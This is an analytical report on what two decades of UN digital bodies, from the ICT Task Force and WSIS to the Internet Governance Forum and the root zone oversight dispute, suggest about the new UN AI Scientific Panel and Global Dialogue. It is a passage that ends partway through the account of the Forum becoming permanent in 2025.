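# What past UN digital governance panels predict for international AI bodies

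## What are UN digital panels, and what counts as success?

UN digital panels are bodies that the United Nations and its member states set up to study, discuss or negotiate questions about digital technology, including how poor countries get online, who runs the internet, how states may behave in one another's computer networks and, most recently, how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The term "panel" is loose, since many of these bodies are called task forces, working groups, advisory bodies or forums. New ones have appeared every few years since 2000, and their outcomes have differed widely.

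The UN General Assembly created the two newest UN digital bodies in August 2025, through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting, first held in Geneva in July 2026. During its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether and how to continue both. By then there should be only two annual reports and two Dialogues to judge them by. The earlier digital bodies have two decades of results, and this report covers what became of them and how much that can tell us about the AI bodies.

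### Who can create a UN body

The powers of UN bodies come from the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, make recommendations and set up any subsidiary bodies it finds necessary. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), 54 states that the Assembly elects, may set up commissions, call conferences and prepare draft treaties for the Assembly. The Secretary-General is the chief administrative officer and carries out any other functions these organs assign. No article of the Charter mentions a power to appoint panels, but Secretaries-General appoint them anyway. *The Rise of High-Level Panels* (von Einsiedel and Fong, 2017) found that they have done so far more often since the 1990s.

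Governments can also act through a summit, but a summit lasts only a few days. They have to ask a permanent office, usually the Secretary-General's, to do any work that follows.

In practice, a panel often has more than one creator. In March 2001, ECOSOC asked the Secretary-General to set up a task force on the digital divide (*Establishment of the Information and Communication Technologies Task Force*, 2001). Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, launched it that November, and in a later speech on the United Nations website he called it the task force "which I established". Its successor, the Global Alliance for ICT (information and communication technologies) and Development, had less backing from ECOSOC. Annan approved it himself in 2006, and ECOSOC (2006) only "took note" of his initiative, which in UN usage means neither approval nor disapproval.

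That difference appears in a body's mandate, the text that creates it and sets its tasks, powers, lifetime and reporting line. When member states write or request the mandate, they have at least agreed that the work is needed. A Secretary-General who acts alone can move faster but has to win governments' support afterwards.

### Why a General Assembly resolution does not bind states

The UN Charter says the General Assembly "may make recommendations", and the Assembly can mostly do no more than that to its members. The Institute of International Law stated in *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987) that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their relations with one another. The Security Council is the exception among UN organs, because members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions.

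A resolution does bind the UN's own staff. According to guidelines from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the same text is a recommendation to governments and a mandate for the Secretariat, the organisation's civil service. So when the Assembly "decides" that the Global Dialogue will meet every year, officials have to organise the meeting, but no government has to attend or change anything at home because of it.

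The Assembly approves the UN's regular budget and divides the cost among the member states, which are then obliged to pay. A state that falls two full years behind can lose its vote. Donors, by contrast, can stop voluntary contributions at any time. Posts in the regular budget therefore give a body a legal claim on every member state, which most recommendations do not.

Resolutions can also influence law more slowly, in several ways listed by the Institute of International Law. A resolution may serve as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as obligatory. It may set out the subjects of a future treaty, though governments remain free to depart from it when drafting. It also binds any state that has accepted it as binding in a treaty. None of these effects is automatic, and they depend a good deal on how many states supported the resolution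 and what they intended by supporting it.

The Assembly cannot compel states to act, so diplomats work hard on texts that nobody will oppose. The UN's *How Decisions are Made at the UN* says that roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions are adopted by consensus. Consensus means only that no state asked for a vote, not that governments have promised money or compliance. Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, without a vote in September 2024, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that six governments, including Russia and Iran, were reluctant and that there was a last-minute attempt to stop the adoption.

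### Panels, forums, negotiations and treaties

An expert panel is a temporary group of people who serve in their personal capacity to study a question and report on it. They do not speak for their governments, so the report does not bind those governments. Members are often senior figures who do little of the writing. Global Policy Forum's *High-Level Panels* describes former heads of state and foreign ministers who were too busy for their duties and left much of the work to a small core staff, especially the staff director. The Scientific Panel is also an expert panel, but its members are specialists, and they were appointed by the General Assembly rather than the Secretary-General.

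A forum is a recurring meeting for discussion that has no power to decide for its participants. Many digital forums are multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. Forums need a secretariat, the permanent staff who run a body between meetings. Without these staff, nobody sets the agenda or keeps a record, and the meetings eventually stop.

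The members of an intergovernmental negotiating group are diplomats with instructions. They work more slowly than experts and produce blander texts, but their governments can accept what they agree on. Two bodies from 2012 show the contrast. *Nothing beats a panel* (Devpolicy, 2012) recounts that UN members agreed at the Rio+20 summit in June to form a 30-member intergovernmental working group to propose new development goals. At the end of July, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced the membership of his own high-level panel, which had an overlapping task but did not consist of governments.

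A panel's name is a poor guide to its type. Governments nominated the members of the UN's "groups of governmental experts" on cybersecurity, and the members bargained over their reports line by line, so these panels belong with the negotiating groups. The ICT Task Force of 2001 fits none of the types neatly. It included governments, companies, foundations, non-governmental organisations and UN agencies, and it was not to run any programmes itself, according to the United Nations' *UN Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) Task Force Launched Today at Headquarters* (2001).

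A treaty is an agreement that a negotiation may produce, not a body. SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, quotes the standard definition from the 1969 Vienna Convention, under which a treaty is a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title. Diplomats first adopt the text, and each state then has to consent to it by a formal act such as ratification. In its glossary, DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, separates this step from both adoption and entry into force, which is when the treaty becomes legally binding.

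### Three yardsticks

Meetings and publications can make a UN body look successful for a long time, so this report measures success by what remained afterwards.

A lasting institution is a body with its own mandate and staff that still works ten years after its creation, or that states have made permanent. Ten years is a judgement call, but it is long enough to outlast the support of the Secretary-General who launched the body, who by custom serves at most two five-year terms. The test is who was on the staff in the tenth year, what they did, and what text authorised their work. The Global Alliance is hard to judge because a decentralised network can fade without anyone closing it. The UN's *Global Alliance for Information Technologies and Development to Be Launched* (2006) described it as mainly such a network and mentioned no end date. Six years later it still existed, but two newly appointed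 co-chairs were reviewing its functioning, its institutional support and its relationship to the UN, according to the ICT4Peace Foundation, whose president was one of the two. To pass, the Alliance would need to have had staff doing actual work in 2016, not just a surviving name or website.

A binding commitment is an obligation under international law, normally in a treaty that a state has ratified. To count, a text must be one that states meant to be legally binding, and it must be in force for at least some of them. The Compact is the borderline example. It doesn't count, because the Assembly adopted it and the Pact for the Future, to which it is annexed, in a resolution that gave states nothing to ratify. But it resembles a treaty in that governments negotiated it in writing, and SPREP lists "pact" as a possible name for a treaty. Norms don't count either, because they are agreed standards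 of conduct that are not legally binding. They can still change what governments do, so the talks on cybersecurity need a separate look.

Capacity means skills, equipment, money or institutions that a country gains and can keep using. To count here, a gain must be a specific thing in a named country that would still be there if the UN body shut tomorrow. It is unclear how much of the Digital Solidarity Fund's spending meets that test. Senegal's president Abdoulaye Wade proposed the fund at the 2003 summit to help pay for connecting poor countries. By April 2009 it had spent about 6 million euros, a substantial part of it from developing countries, and was nearly out of cash. Daniel Pimienta, a member of its board, hoped that some of the money had turned into "people and project experiences". Geiger (2009) replied in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* that the secretariat had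 spent a lot on administration and on publicising its fundraising principle, without much success. The 6 million total alone does not show how much went to experience that stayed with people in Dakar or Bamako, which would count as capacity, and how much went to salaries in Geneva, which would not.

These tests are hard to pass, and they leave out convening. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, in its *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), stressed the UN's unique role in bringing people together to build scientific and political consensus. That may well be what the UN does best. But if convening counted as success, almost any panel would succeed just by meeting.

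### When a later body takes up the idea

A fourth effect, weaker than the others but much more common, is that a later body takes up something a panel recommended or tried. Founding texts often provide evidence of this. For example, the Assembly's resolution on the Scientific Panel refers back to the Compact, in which states had already decided to establish such a panel.

Uptake should be counted separately, partly because a government can welcome an idea in a resolution without funding it or giving anything up. Credit is also hard to assign, since popular ideas tend to circulate in several places at once, and a later body might have reached the same proposal without the earlier report. The worst problem is double counting. When the ICT Task Force's mandate ran out at the end of 2005, a UN text reposted as *What is the United Nations Information and Communication Technologies Task Force?*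 (2006) noted that the Task Force's task was "not finished" and pointed to the new Global Alliance. If handing a task to a successor counted as lasting success, every body in a chain could be counted as successful even if no country gained anything.

In the 2026 annual report of UNDP, the UN's development agency, the pages on AI governance are headed "From Advisory to Institution: Building a Lasting Architecture". The heading combines the move from advice to institution, which has happened, with the hope that the institution will last. The Scientific Panel's first members serve three years, until February 2029, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

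### The cases, 2000 to 2026

The entries below are not independent of one another. Governments at the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005, asked for the finance task force, the working group on internet governance and the Internet Governance Forum. UNCTAD's *Implementing World Summit on the Information Society Outcomes* (2025) traces the summit's influence through every later international agreement on digital development up to the Compact. Two entries are not strictly UN bodies. The Digital Solidarity Fund was a private foundation that developed alongside the summit, and the Compact is an agreement, but both are too closely connected to the other entries to leave out.

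| Case | Creator | Type | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT Task Force | Secretary-General, at ECOSOC's request | Multistakeholder advisory body | 2001–2005 |
| World Summit on the Information Society | General Assembly, on a proposal from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Summit | Two meetings, 2003 and 2005 |
| Task Force on Financial Mechanisms | Secretary-General, at the summit's request | Advisory task force | 2004 |
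| Working Group on Internet Governance | Secretary-General, at the summit's request | Multistakeholder expert panel | 2004–2005 |
| Groups of Governmental Experts on cybersecurity | General Assembly | Negotiating groups of government nominees | Six groups between 2004 and 2021 |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | Private founders in Geneva with President Wade | Foundation | From 2005; near collapse in 2009 |
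| Internet Governance Forum | Secretary-General, at the summit's request | Multistakeholder forum | Since 2006; permanent since 2025 |
| Global Alliance for ICT and Development | Secretary-General | Multistakeholder network | From 2006; under review in 2012 |
| World Conference on International Telecommunications, Dubai | ITU | Treaty conference | December 2012 |
| High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | Secretary-General | Expert panel | 2018–2019 |
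| Open-ended working groups on cybersecurity | General Assembly | Negotiating groups open to all states | 2019–2021 and 2021–2025 |
| Committee on a cybercrime convention | General Assembly | Treaty negotiation | From 2019; text adopted in 2024 |
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | Secretary-General | Expert panel | 2023–2024 |
| Global Digital Compact | General Assembly | Non-binding agreement | Adopted in September 2024 |
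| Scientific Panel | General Assembly | Expert panel | Since 2025; first members serve 2026–2029 |
| Global Dialogue | General Assembly | Multistakeholder forum | Since 2025; first full meeting in July 2026 |

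## Did the first task forces on the digital divide build lasting capacity?

The task forces mostly did not build lasting capacity. Between 2000 and 2006 the G8 and the UN created four bodies to help close the digital divide, the gap between people who can and cannot use phones, computers and the internet. A private fund developed alongside them. Their clearest legacy is a small non-profit, the Global e-Schools and Communities Initiative (GeSCI), which was still training African teachers and officials more than a decade after its launch. Phone and internet use grew enormously in poor countries during these years, but much more because of private investment than because of the task forces.

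### The G8's Digital Opportunity Task Force

The UN's first efforts followed a model from outside the UN. After a summit in Okinawa in July 2000, the G8 (seven rich democracies and Russia) formed the Digital Opportunity Task Force, or DOT Force. Its members came from the governments of G8 and developing countries, companies such as Accenture and Hewlett-Packard, non-profits and international agencies. In Genoa in July 2001, G8 leaders endorsed the group's plan to spread digital technology and its benefits. The members then split into teams on subjects such as national strategies, access, skills and health.

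The Digital Opportunity Task Force (DOT Force) left the projects and their funding largely to individual partners. France, for instance, had a $6.5 million project for a network of internet access points in Africa, and Italy began work on government computer systems with Albania, Jordan, Mozambique, Nigeria and Tunisia. In the closing report, *Digital Opportunities for All* (2002), the chair, Peter Harder, credited the teams with more than 20 major initiatives.

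Many of these had barely started. The skills team had finished its planning, a finance and advice network for entrepreneurs was still a proposal, and a scheme for sharing local knowledge had run a pilot in villages around Pondicherry, India. Harder was writing less than a year after Genoa, too early to know which projects would last. The DOT Force, a temporary G8 process, closed with that report and named the UN ICT Task Force as one of the bodies that would carry on its agenda.

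### The UN ICT Task Force

The UN ICT Task Force of 2001 had a similar mix of members. Khan (2023), in *Talal Abu-Ghazaleh A World Leader in Business*, lists ten each from governments, technology companies, civil society and international organisations. Khan was the Task Force's executive coordinator and calls his book "a paean" to Abu-Ghazaleh, a businessman who co-chaired the Task Force. He is therefore a better source on its membership than on its achievements.

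Their job was to get governments, companies and UN agencies to use technology to pursue the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2015 on poverty, health and education. They had no grants to give out, and the UN ICT Task Force itself relied on voluntary contributions. Its *Third annual report of the Information and Communication Technologies Task Force*, which covers the year to February 2005, lists ten contributors, including Canada, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Nokia and the World Economic Forum. It also reports that unpredictable income sometimes delayed agreed plans and that members shared the cost unevenly.

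Most of the outputs in that report are meetings, studies and books. Some of the meetings influenced later work. More than 300 people attended a forum on internet governance in March 2004, and the results went to the UN working group whose proposals led to the Internet Governance Forum. But that kind of influence isn't capacity in the sense used here.

The training courses came closer to building lasting capacity. In 2004 the Task Force, UNITAR and Intel trained 130 diplomats and officials from 88 countries in computer skills and internet policy, and 40% of them were ambassadors or senior delegates. But diplomats rotate, and the skills an ambassador learns in New York may never reach a ministry at home. A year-long online course for the ministries themselves was better suited to the goal, but it accepted just over 100 people from 35 developing countries, or about three per country, and some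 of them may not have finished.

The Task Force also joined a partnership, led by UNCTAD, that was drawing up common indicators to measure the spread of technology and helping developing countries to collect statistics. Better national statistics could well outlast the Task Force. But the partnership had about ten members, including the World Bank and the OECD, so the Task Force deserves only a small share of the credit.

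Members of the UN ICT Task Force seem to have been realistic about its progress. Their third report describes earlier technology projects as "often standalone, frequently unsustainable" pilots, and calls the effort to build technology into development policy a work in progress. Annan had already extended the task force's mandate once, to the end of 2005, and in July 2004 he backed a proposal for a successor.

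### The financing review and the Digital Solidarity Fund

Who should pay was a central issue at the first World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in 2003. President Wade of Senegal wanted a new fund. Geiger recalled that governments were unwilling to create one because they expected it to require a lot of administration. Instead, they asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan to review existing sources of finance by the end of 2004. Annan asked UNDP to lead the review and work with the World Bank and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

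The Task Force on Financial Mechanisms (2005) found that private companies had become the main investors in networks. Governments had opened their telecoms markets and sold state operators, and investors had put in tens of billions of dollars. Over a billion people had gained access to phones, computers or the internet in about fifteen years. As private investment grew, donors and development banks spent less on networks and more on encouraging market reforms.

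The reviewers also listed what investors had neglected: remote rural areas, small islands, cables linking poor neighbouring countries, and training for regulators and other officials. They thought most administrations would need substantially more money for training. They offered options without formally endorsing any, and declined to assess Wade's fund because it was not yet operating. The report's analysis was useful, but it did not commit anyone to pay for anything.

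Meanwhile, Wade and his partners in Geneva had gone ahead without the summit and opened a private foundation, the Digital Solidarity Fund, in March 2005. GISWatch's *Post-Wsis Spaces For Building A Global Information Society* counts 23 founding members (14 states, eight cities and regions, and one international organisation) and a board of 24, split equally among public authorities, companies and civil society. At the launch, Nigeria, Algeria and France together pledged €1.3 million, according to swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity*. About 200 cities and towns also backed the idea, but the government of Switzerland, the host country, had not decided whether to contribute.

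The founders hoped for a steadier income from a voluntary contribution of 1% on sales of information technology. Nobody had to pay it, and the proposed AI capacity fund would have the same weakness if it relied on gifts. Geiger thought that basing the foundation in Geneva, with Swiss salaries, had been one of the main mistakes. Wade and the foundation's new president came to doubt that the 1% idea could work, and wanted to move the foundation to Africa and have it manage projects.

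The fund's members met in Lyon in November 2008 and could not agree. In January 2009 they met again in Bamako, ordered an audit and put Wade in charge in the interim. By April the audit had apparently not begun, and the remaining cash would last only until the next assembly, due by late May. It is unclear whether or when anyone formally closed the fund.

The fund probably raised little more than the roughly €6 million it had spent by then, which is about the size of France's single project under the DOT Force. It paid for internet access for groups fighting HIV/AIDS in Burkina Faso and Burundi, and for computers and training at the town hall of Banda Aceh in Indonesia, which the 2004 tsunami had destroyed. The equipment in Banda Aceh would count as capacity if the town could maintain it after the grant ended, but whether the town could do so is not known.

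### The Global Alliance for ICT and Development

The Global Alliance, chaired by Intel's chairman, Craig Barrett, first met in Kuala Lumpur in June 2006. *Foundations of the Global Alliance for ICT and Development* (Celik, 2007) collects its founding texts. Under these texts, the Alliance kept the Task Force's broad aim of using technology to reach the UN's development goals, with a focus on education, health, entrepreneurship and government. But it opened participation to everyone and set up far more bodies and networks: a steering committee, a strategy council of 60, a group of high-level advisers, a network of "champions", regional networks, stakeholder networks and expert communities.

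The secretariat was small, and voluntary contributions were again the only funding. Under its founding texts, the Alliance would cost the UN's regular budget nothing, and its regional networks and expert communities would have to raise their own funds. It would not run programmes, make policy or negotiate. Despite its limited means and role, important participants expected it to "trigger significant action", according to the same texts.

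Some people doubted from the start that it was needed. A commentator for APC, an international network of civil-society internet groups, pointed out that UN agencies, donors and development banks already had their own technology programmes, and that the Task Force's mandate had been very similar.

The Alliance held yearly forums and joined events run by others. eGov's *Forum gets in action frame* (2011) reports that the theme of the fifth forum, in Abu Dhabi in December 2010, was still "Moving from Advocacy to Action", and that participants agreed they had discussed enough to start carrying out plans. The main new product there was the MDG eNabler, a free set of web tools to help governments plan technology projects. Khan writes that some 75 developing countries have used it successfully. If so, it may be the Alliance's most useful legacy, but "used" could mean anything from one trial run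 to a national plan.

Two years later, the Alliance was doing very little. The Global Alliance for ICT and Development's *Follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society* (2013) describes only one "key event" for 2012, a panel discussion at the Rio+20 summit. The two new co-chairs also carried out their review that year and were due to send their recommendations to the UN in September. As with the fund, it is unclear when or how the Alliance ended. But it almost certainly fails the ten-year test, since it was down to one panel in its sixth year.

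The change of Secretary-General may not explain the Alliance's decline. In its account of 2006, GISWatch named Ban Ki-moon's level of interest as a risk for all the summit's follow-up bodies, but according to Khan, Ban readily agreed to become the Alliance's chief patron. If Khan is right, the Alliance declined despite keeping its support at the top, but a patron's support does not by itself fund staff.

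### Why the schools initiative survived

GeSCI began as a joint project of two Task Force working groups and launched at the Geneva summit in December 2003, with Canada, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland as founding countries. It soon had an independent secretariat in Dublin. In 2011 it moved to Nairobi, and in 2017 it had staff in Kenya, Namibia, Tunisia, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire, according to Strategic Connections' *Report of Independent Organizational Evaluation of Sida Core Funding* (2017). Its staff helped education ministries bring technology into teaching, trained secondary-school teachers, and ran a leadership course for officials from 16 African countries. GeSCI passes the ten-year test, though it is a spin-off and no longer a UN body.

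The evidence that GeSCI built capacity is favourable but thin. Strategic Connections, a Nairobi consultancy that GeSCI hired, chose a method that concentrates on what has worked well, and its consultants visited only a few schools. In their survey, 23% of the science and technology teachers and 21% of the principals replied. Including former students of the leadership course, the response rate was 42%, which the consultants took as a guarantee that the results were representative. A 42% response can't guarantee that, because satisfied people may have been more likely to answer. The consultants were more cautious about impact, writing that the work "may have contributed to a number of potential impacts". Still, teachers who know how to use technology in class would keep that skill if GeSCI closed, which makes it more lasting than most of the Task Force's outputs.

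GeSCI had several things that the Task Force lacked. It was a separate legal entity, so it continued after the Task Force's mandate ended. It had one fairly narrow task and did the work itself. It also had donors who funded the organisation and not only events. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, gave it core funding from 2013 to 2016, and the Mastercard Foundation supported its programmes for five years.

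Legal independence can't be the whole explanation, because the Digital Solidarity Fund had it too. The fund also had more founding governments behind it than GeSCI did. But it passed money on to other people's projects, and its plan for a regular income never worked. When GeSCI went back to a donor, it could point to schools and trained officials as results of its last grant. That seems the more important difference, although it is hard to be sure from only two organisations. GeSCI's position was not secure either. The evaluation rated its progress towards financial sustainability and a wider range of donors as weak.

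Looking only at the initiatives that survived could also mislead. The DOT Force alone claimed more than 20 initiatives, and the UN bodies encouraged many others, so we would expect a few to survive through luck or a determined director. Khan names another survivor, the Global Initiative for Inclusive ICT, which private-sector activists started in 2006 with the Alliance's support. It too has a narrow task, making technology accessible to people with disabilities. The pattern is suggestive, but testing it would require a list of all the initiatives, including the narrow and independent ones that failed.

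### Connectivity grew mostly without them

The Broadband Commission for Digital Development has lasted well beyond ten years. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, set it up in 2010 to campaign for high-speed internet access, and by 2012 ITU was listing it among its own initiatives. Unlike the Global Alliance, it could rely on established agencies with their own staff and budgets. It brings together agency heads, ministers and company executives, sets targets, and publishes a yearly report on the state of broadband. But it is an advocacy body that does not build networks or train teachers, so its survival is not evidence of capacity in any particular country.

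Advocates of the task forces can reasonably say that the groups' advice made markets work better. Khan makes the strongest such claim. He says the Task Force helped arrange policy seminars in 35 African countries between 2001 and 2005, and that the result was "a veritable communications revolution". He also attributes $56 billion in investment commitments to the Connect Africa Summit of October 2007, which the Alliance organised with ITU, the World Bank and Rwanda.

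The timing makes it hard to credit the UN ICT Task Force with investment in developing countries' networks. The Task Force on Financial Mechanisms put the peak of investment by rich-country companies at around 1999–2000, before the ICT Task Force existed. Investment fell after the dot-com crash and then recovered, with a growing share from domestic companies and from other developing countries. The Task Force on Financial Mechanisms also found that investment went together with open markets and independent regulators, so a seminar that persuaded a government to reform could have mattered a great deal. But the World Bank and other lenders were pressing for the same reforms with far more money. To credit the ICT Task Force with such reforms, we would want at least one example of a country that changed its rules because of a seminar, and Khan's account of the seminars names none. Companies may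 also have already planned the $56 billion of investment they announced in Kigali.

The share of the world's population online rose from 20% in 2009 to nearly 70%, according to *World Wide Web Foundation er lagt ned*, digi.no's report on the foundation's closure. The Digital Solidarity Fund was already running out of money in 2009, and the Global Alliance was down to one panel by 2012. Most of the growth therefore came when the two bodies had little or nothing left to contribute.

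Markets left large gaps in access. Khan reports that mobile broadband coverage in 2022 was 87% in East Africa but only 61% in Central Africa, that about 210 million Africans still had no coverage, and that many others could not afford the service available to them. The financing review described roughly the same gaps in 2005. Filling them would have taken sustained public money, which none of these bodies had.

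## How did a 2005 working group lead to a permanent Internet forum?

The Working Group on Internet Governance could not agree on who should oversee the internet's central list of addresses, so it kept that question separate from an easier proposal to create a discussion forum. At the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis in November 2005, governments agreed to create the forum and left oversight with the United States. The Internet Governance Forum has met since 2006, and the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025. Two more UN working groups took up the oversight dispute but could not agree on any recommendations. The US gave up its oversight role in 2016 through a process outside the UN.

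### The dispute over the root zone file

The root zone file is the master list of the internet's top-level domains, such as .com and .ke, and the servers that hold each domain's records. Computers rely on copies of this list to find addresses, so if someone deleted a country's domain from it, websites and email under that domain would gradually stop working.

In the early 2000s the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, managed the list, but the US Department of Commerce had to approve every change. According to InternetNews' *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS*, this gave the department a veto over more than 250 top-level domains. Every other country's national domain therefore depended on US consent. American officials had earlier promised to hand control to ICANN eventually.

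Governments clashed over how the internet should be run at the summit's first meeting, in Geneva in 2003. Markus Kummer, who mediated there for Switzerland, described the talks in a book of essays from the United Nations ICT Task Force (2005). One camp wanted private companies to keep the lead in running the internet, and the other wanted more cooperation between governments, with some role for the UN. They argued about governments' part in "public policy issues", but nobody was willing or able to say what those were. The engineers and companies that ran the internet were shut out of the negotiations. Governments agreed only to ask Secretary-General Kofi Annan to set up a working group that would investigate and make proposals before the second meeting, in Tunis.

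### Forty people and four models

Annan announced the group's 40 members in November 2004. They came from governments, companies and civil society, and served in their personal capacity. Officials from Saudi Arabia, Iran, Cuba, Japan and the United Kingdom took part, but none from the US government. Nitin Desai, Annan's adviser on the summit, chaired the group, and Kummer ran the secretariat. The members met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005, and held consultations open to outsiders at each meeting.

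Members spent the first months describing how the internet worked and did not start discussing recommendations until April. Desai thought this order explained much of the group's success. For example, when members went through each step in changing the root zone file, they could see that the political question concerned only one step, authorising the change. He wrote that agreeing on how things worked often settled how they should work.

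The working group also had to define internet governance. Some members wanted the definition to say what governance ought to be, but those who wanted a plain description prevailed. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) defined internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that governments, companies and civil society develop and apply "in their respective roles" and that shape the internet's evolution and use. The definition covers spam, cybercrime and connection costs as well as domain names. It doesn't specify what each group's role is, which probably helped it last. Governments adopted it in Tunis and reaffirmed it in 2025.

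Oversight was the hardest subject. The members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, which was a clear criticism of the existing system. They did not agree on what should replace it. At their last meeting, the members working on oversight split into four small groups, and each group wrote its own model. The full group accepted all four without further debate on their substance.

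| Model | Who would oversee ICANN | Role of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, which would take over the US Commerce Department's role | Advisory |
| 2 | No new oversight body, but perhaps a stronger role for the committee of governments that advised ICANN | Full and equal part in the proposed forum |
| 3 | An International Internet Council, with governments in the lead | Advisory |
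| 4 | A committee appointed by a government-led Global Internet Policy Council, overseeing a reformed ICANN linked to the UN | Observers in the council; companies would lead the reformed ICANN; equal part in a discussion forum |

Desai defended the group's decision not to choose a model. He argued that if it had backed one, everyone who disliked that model might have rejected the rest of the report too.

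Members of the working group had noticed that governments, companies and civil society had no global meeting place to discuss internet policy together. The OECD, for instance, discussed some of these issues, but most developing countries were not members. The group readily accepted a draft recommendation for a forum with a "very lightweight structure", preferably linked to the UN. The forum was compatible with all four models, so governments could adopt it whatever they decided about ICANN.

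### Why Tunis adopted only the forum

The US government set out its position before the working group's report was public. On 30 June 2005, about two weeks after the group's last meeting, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005). The agency said the US would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone file and keep overseeing ICANN. It accepted that other governments had legitimate concerns about their own national domains, and encouraged further dialogue with all stakeholders in several venues rather than one central body.

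The statement ruled out moving authorisation to a new international body, but it was compatible with a forum for discussion. Critics in the United States thought the policy was out of date. The Internet Governance Project's *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005) welcomed officials' decision to put the policy in writing, but argued that the debate had moved on and that US policy must too.

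Geist (2005), in *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*, considered which model governments might agree on. He thought the US would refuse Models 1 and 4 and few other countries would accept Model 2, which had no oversight body, so only Model 3 remained. Governments instead settled on something close to Model 2.

Governments agreed to create the Internet Governance Forum at the last minute. A World Summit on the Information Society subcommittee chaired by Masood Khan, Pakistan's ambassador, met seven times between 13 and 15 November and had proposals from nine delegations and regional groups for just one section of the text. In the resulting *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments asked the Secretary-General to convene the Forum by mid-2006 and to examine within five years whether it should continue. They gave it twelve tasks, including discussing policy,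 sharing good practice and identifying emerging issues. They also agreed that it would be non-binding, have no oversight function and stay out of the internet's daily operations.

Governments that objected to US control won agreement on the principles that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and that no country should be involved in decisions about another's national domain. The agreement also promised a process of "enhanced cooperation", through which governments could carry out their responsibilities for international internet policy on an equal footing. But it created no body to run that process and did not change who authorised the root zone file.

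The main reason was probably that the US could get what it wanted without any agreement. Its control rested on its own arrangements with ICANN, so the summit could not end it by a vote, and if the talks failed, the existing system would continue. The other governments needed American consent and had no common alternative to put forward. Creating the forum did not require anyone to give anything up. The published texts don't record what delegations traded in private, but their timing and wording fit this explanation well.

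Even if the working group had been unanimous, it probably would not have changed the American position. But the group's choice to present the forum separately may have mattered a good deal, because it let governments reject a new oversight body and keep the forum.

### What became of the oversight dispute

Governments had wanted enhanced cooperation to begin by the end of March 2006, but they never agreed on what it meant. Some wanted a new intergovernmental body, while others thought better communication among existing organisations was enough. One contributor to the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation, which the UN convened years later to settle the matter, argued that the term was meant to be "vague enough to allow the contending parties to pretend" that they had solved the problem. The later talks give this critic's view some support.

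The first working group on enhanced cooperation sat in 2013 and 2014 and ended without agreed recommendations. At the summit's ten-year review, in December 2015, the General Assembly noted that governments still held "divergent views" and asked for a second group. This group had 22 member states and 20 members from companies, civil society, technical bodies, universities and international organisations, and it met five times between September 2016 and January 2018. Its Brazilian chair, Benedicto Fonseca Filho, wrote in the Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) that members could not agree on whether governments needed a new mechanism, or even on the nature, objectives and scope of enhanced cooperation. They therefore decided to submit no recommendations.

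Meanwhile, the US had given up the role that started the argument. It was still refusing to in 2008, when Intellectual Property Watch's *US Will Not Give Up Oversight of Internet Domain Name Root Zone* reported that NTIA distinguished its agreement with ICANN, which was meant to lead to a transition, from its authority over the root zone file. In March 2014, NTIA announced that it would hand over its remaining role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments worked out the new arrangements through ICANN. The US contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, and changes to the root zone file no longer need a US official's approval.

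The UN debate may have kept some pressure on Washington. But the announcement came nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, which had damaged trust in American control of the internet, so the UN probably deserves little of the credit. The American condition also ruled out the intergovernmental council that many critics wanted.

The timing shows that the dispute was about more than the root zone file. The second group on enhanced cooperation first met on 30 September 2016, the day before the contract lapsed, and it still failed more than a year after US oversight ended. Governments disagreed about how much authority they should have over internet policy in general, and settling who approved changes to the file did not resolve that disagreement.

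### From a five-year trial to a permanent forum

The Forum held its first meeting in Athens in 2006. Governments renewed its mandate in 2010 and again in 2015, this time for ten years. Besides its annual conference, it now has an advisory group drawn from governments, companies and civil society, a leadership panel appointed by the Secretary-General, and networks that work on particular subjects between meetings.

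The Forum became permanent through the summit's twenty-year review. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German academic who had served on the 2005 working group, described the negotiations in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. When the final round opened on 9 December 2025, most governments seemed fairly satisfied with the draft. By 12 December, some had objected to 55 of its 127 paragraphs, and the US had said it could not support the text. The President of the General Assembly put together a compromise overnight. A group of leading US technology organisations also wrote to urge the State Department to keep supporting the Forum. On 17 December, the US spoke last, listed its reservations and did not ask for a vote.

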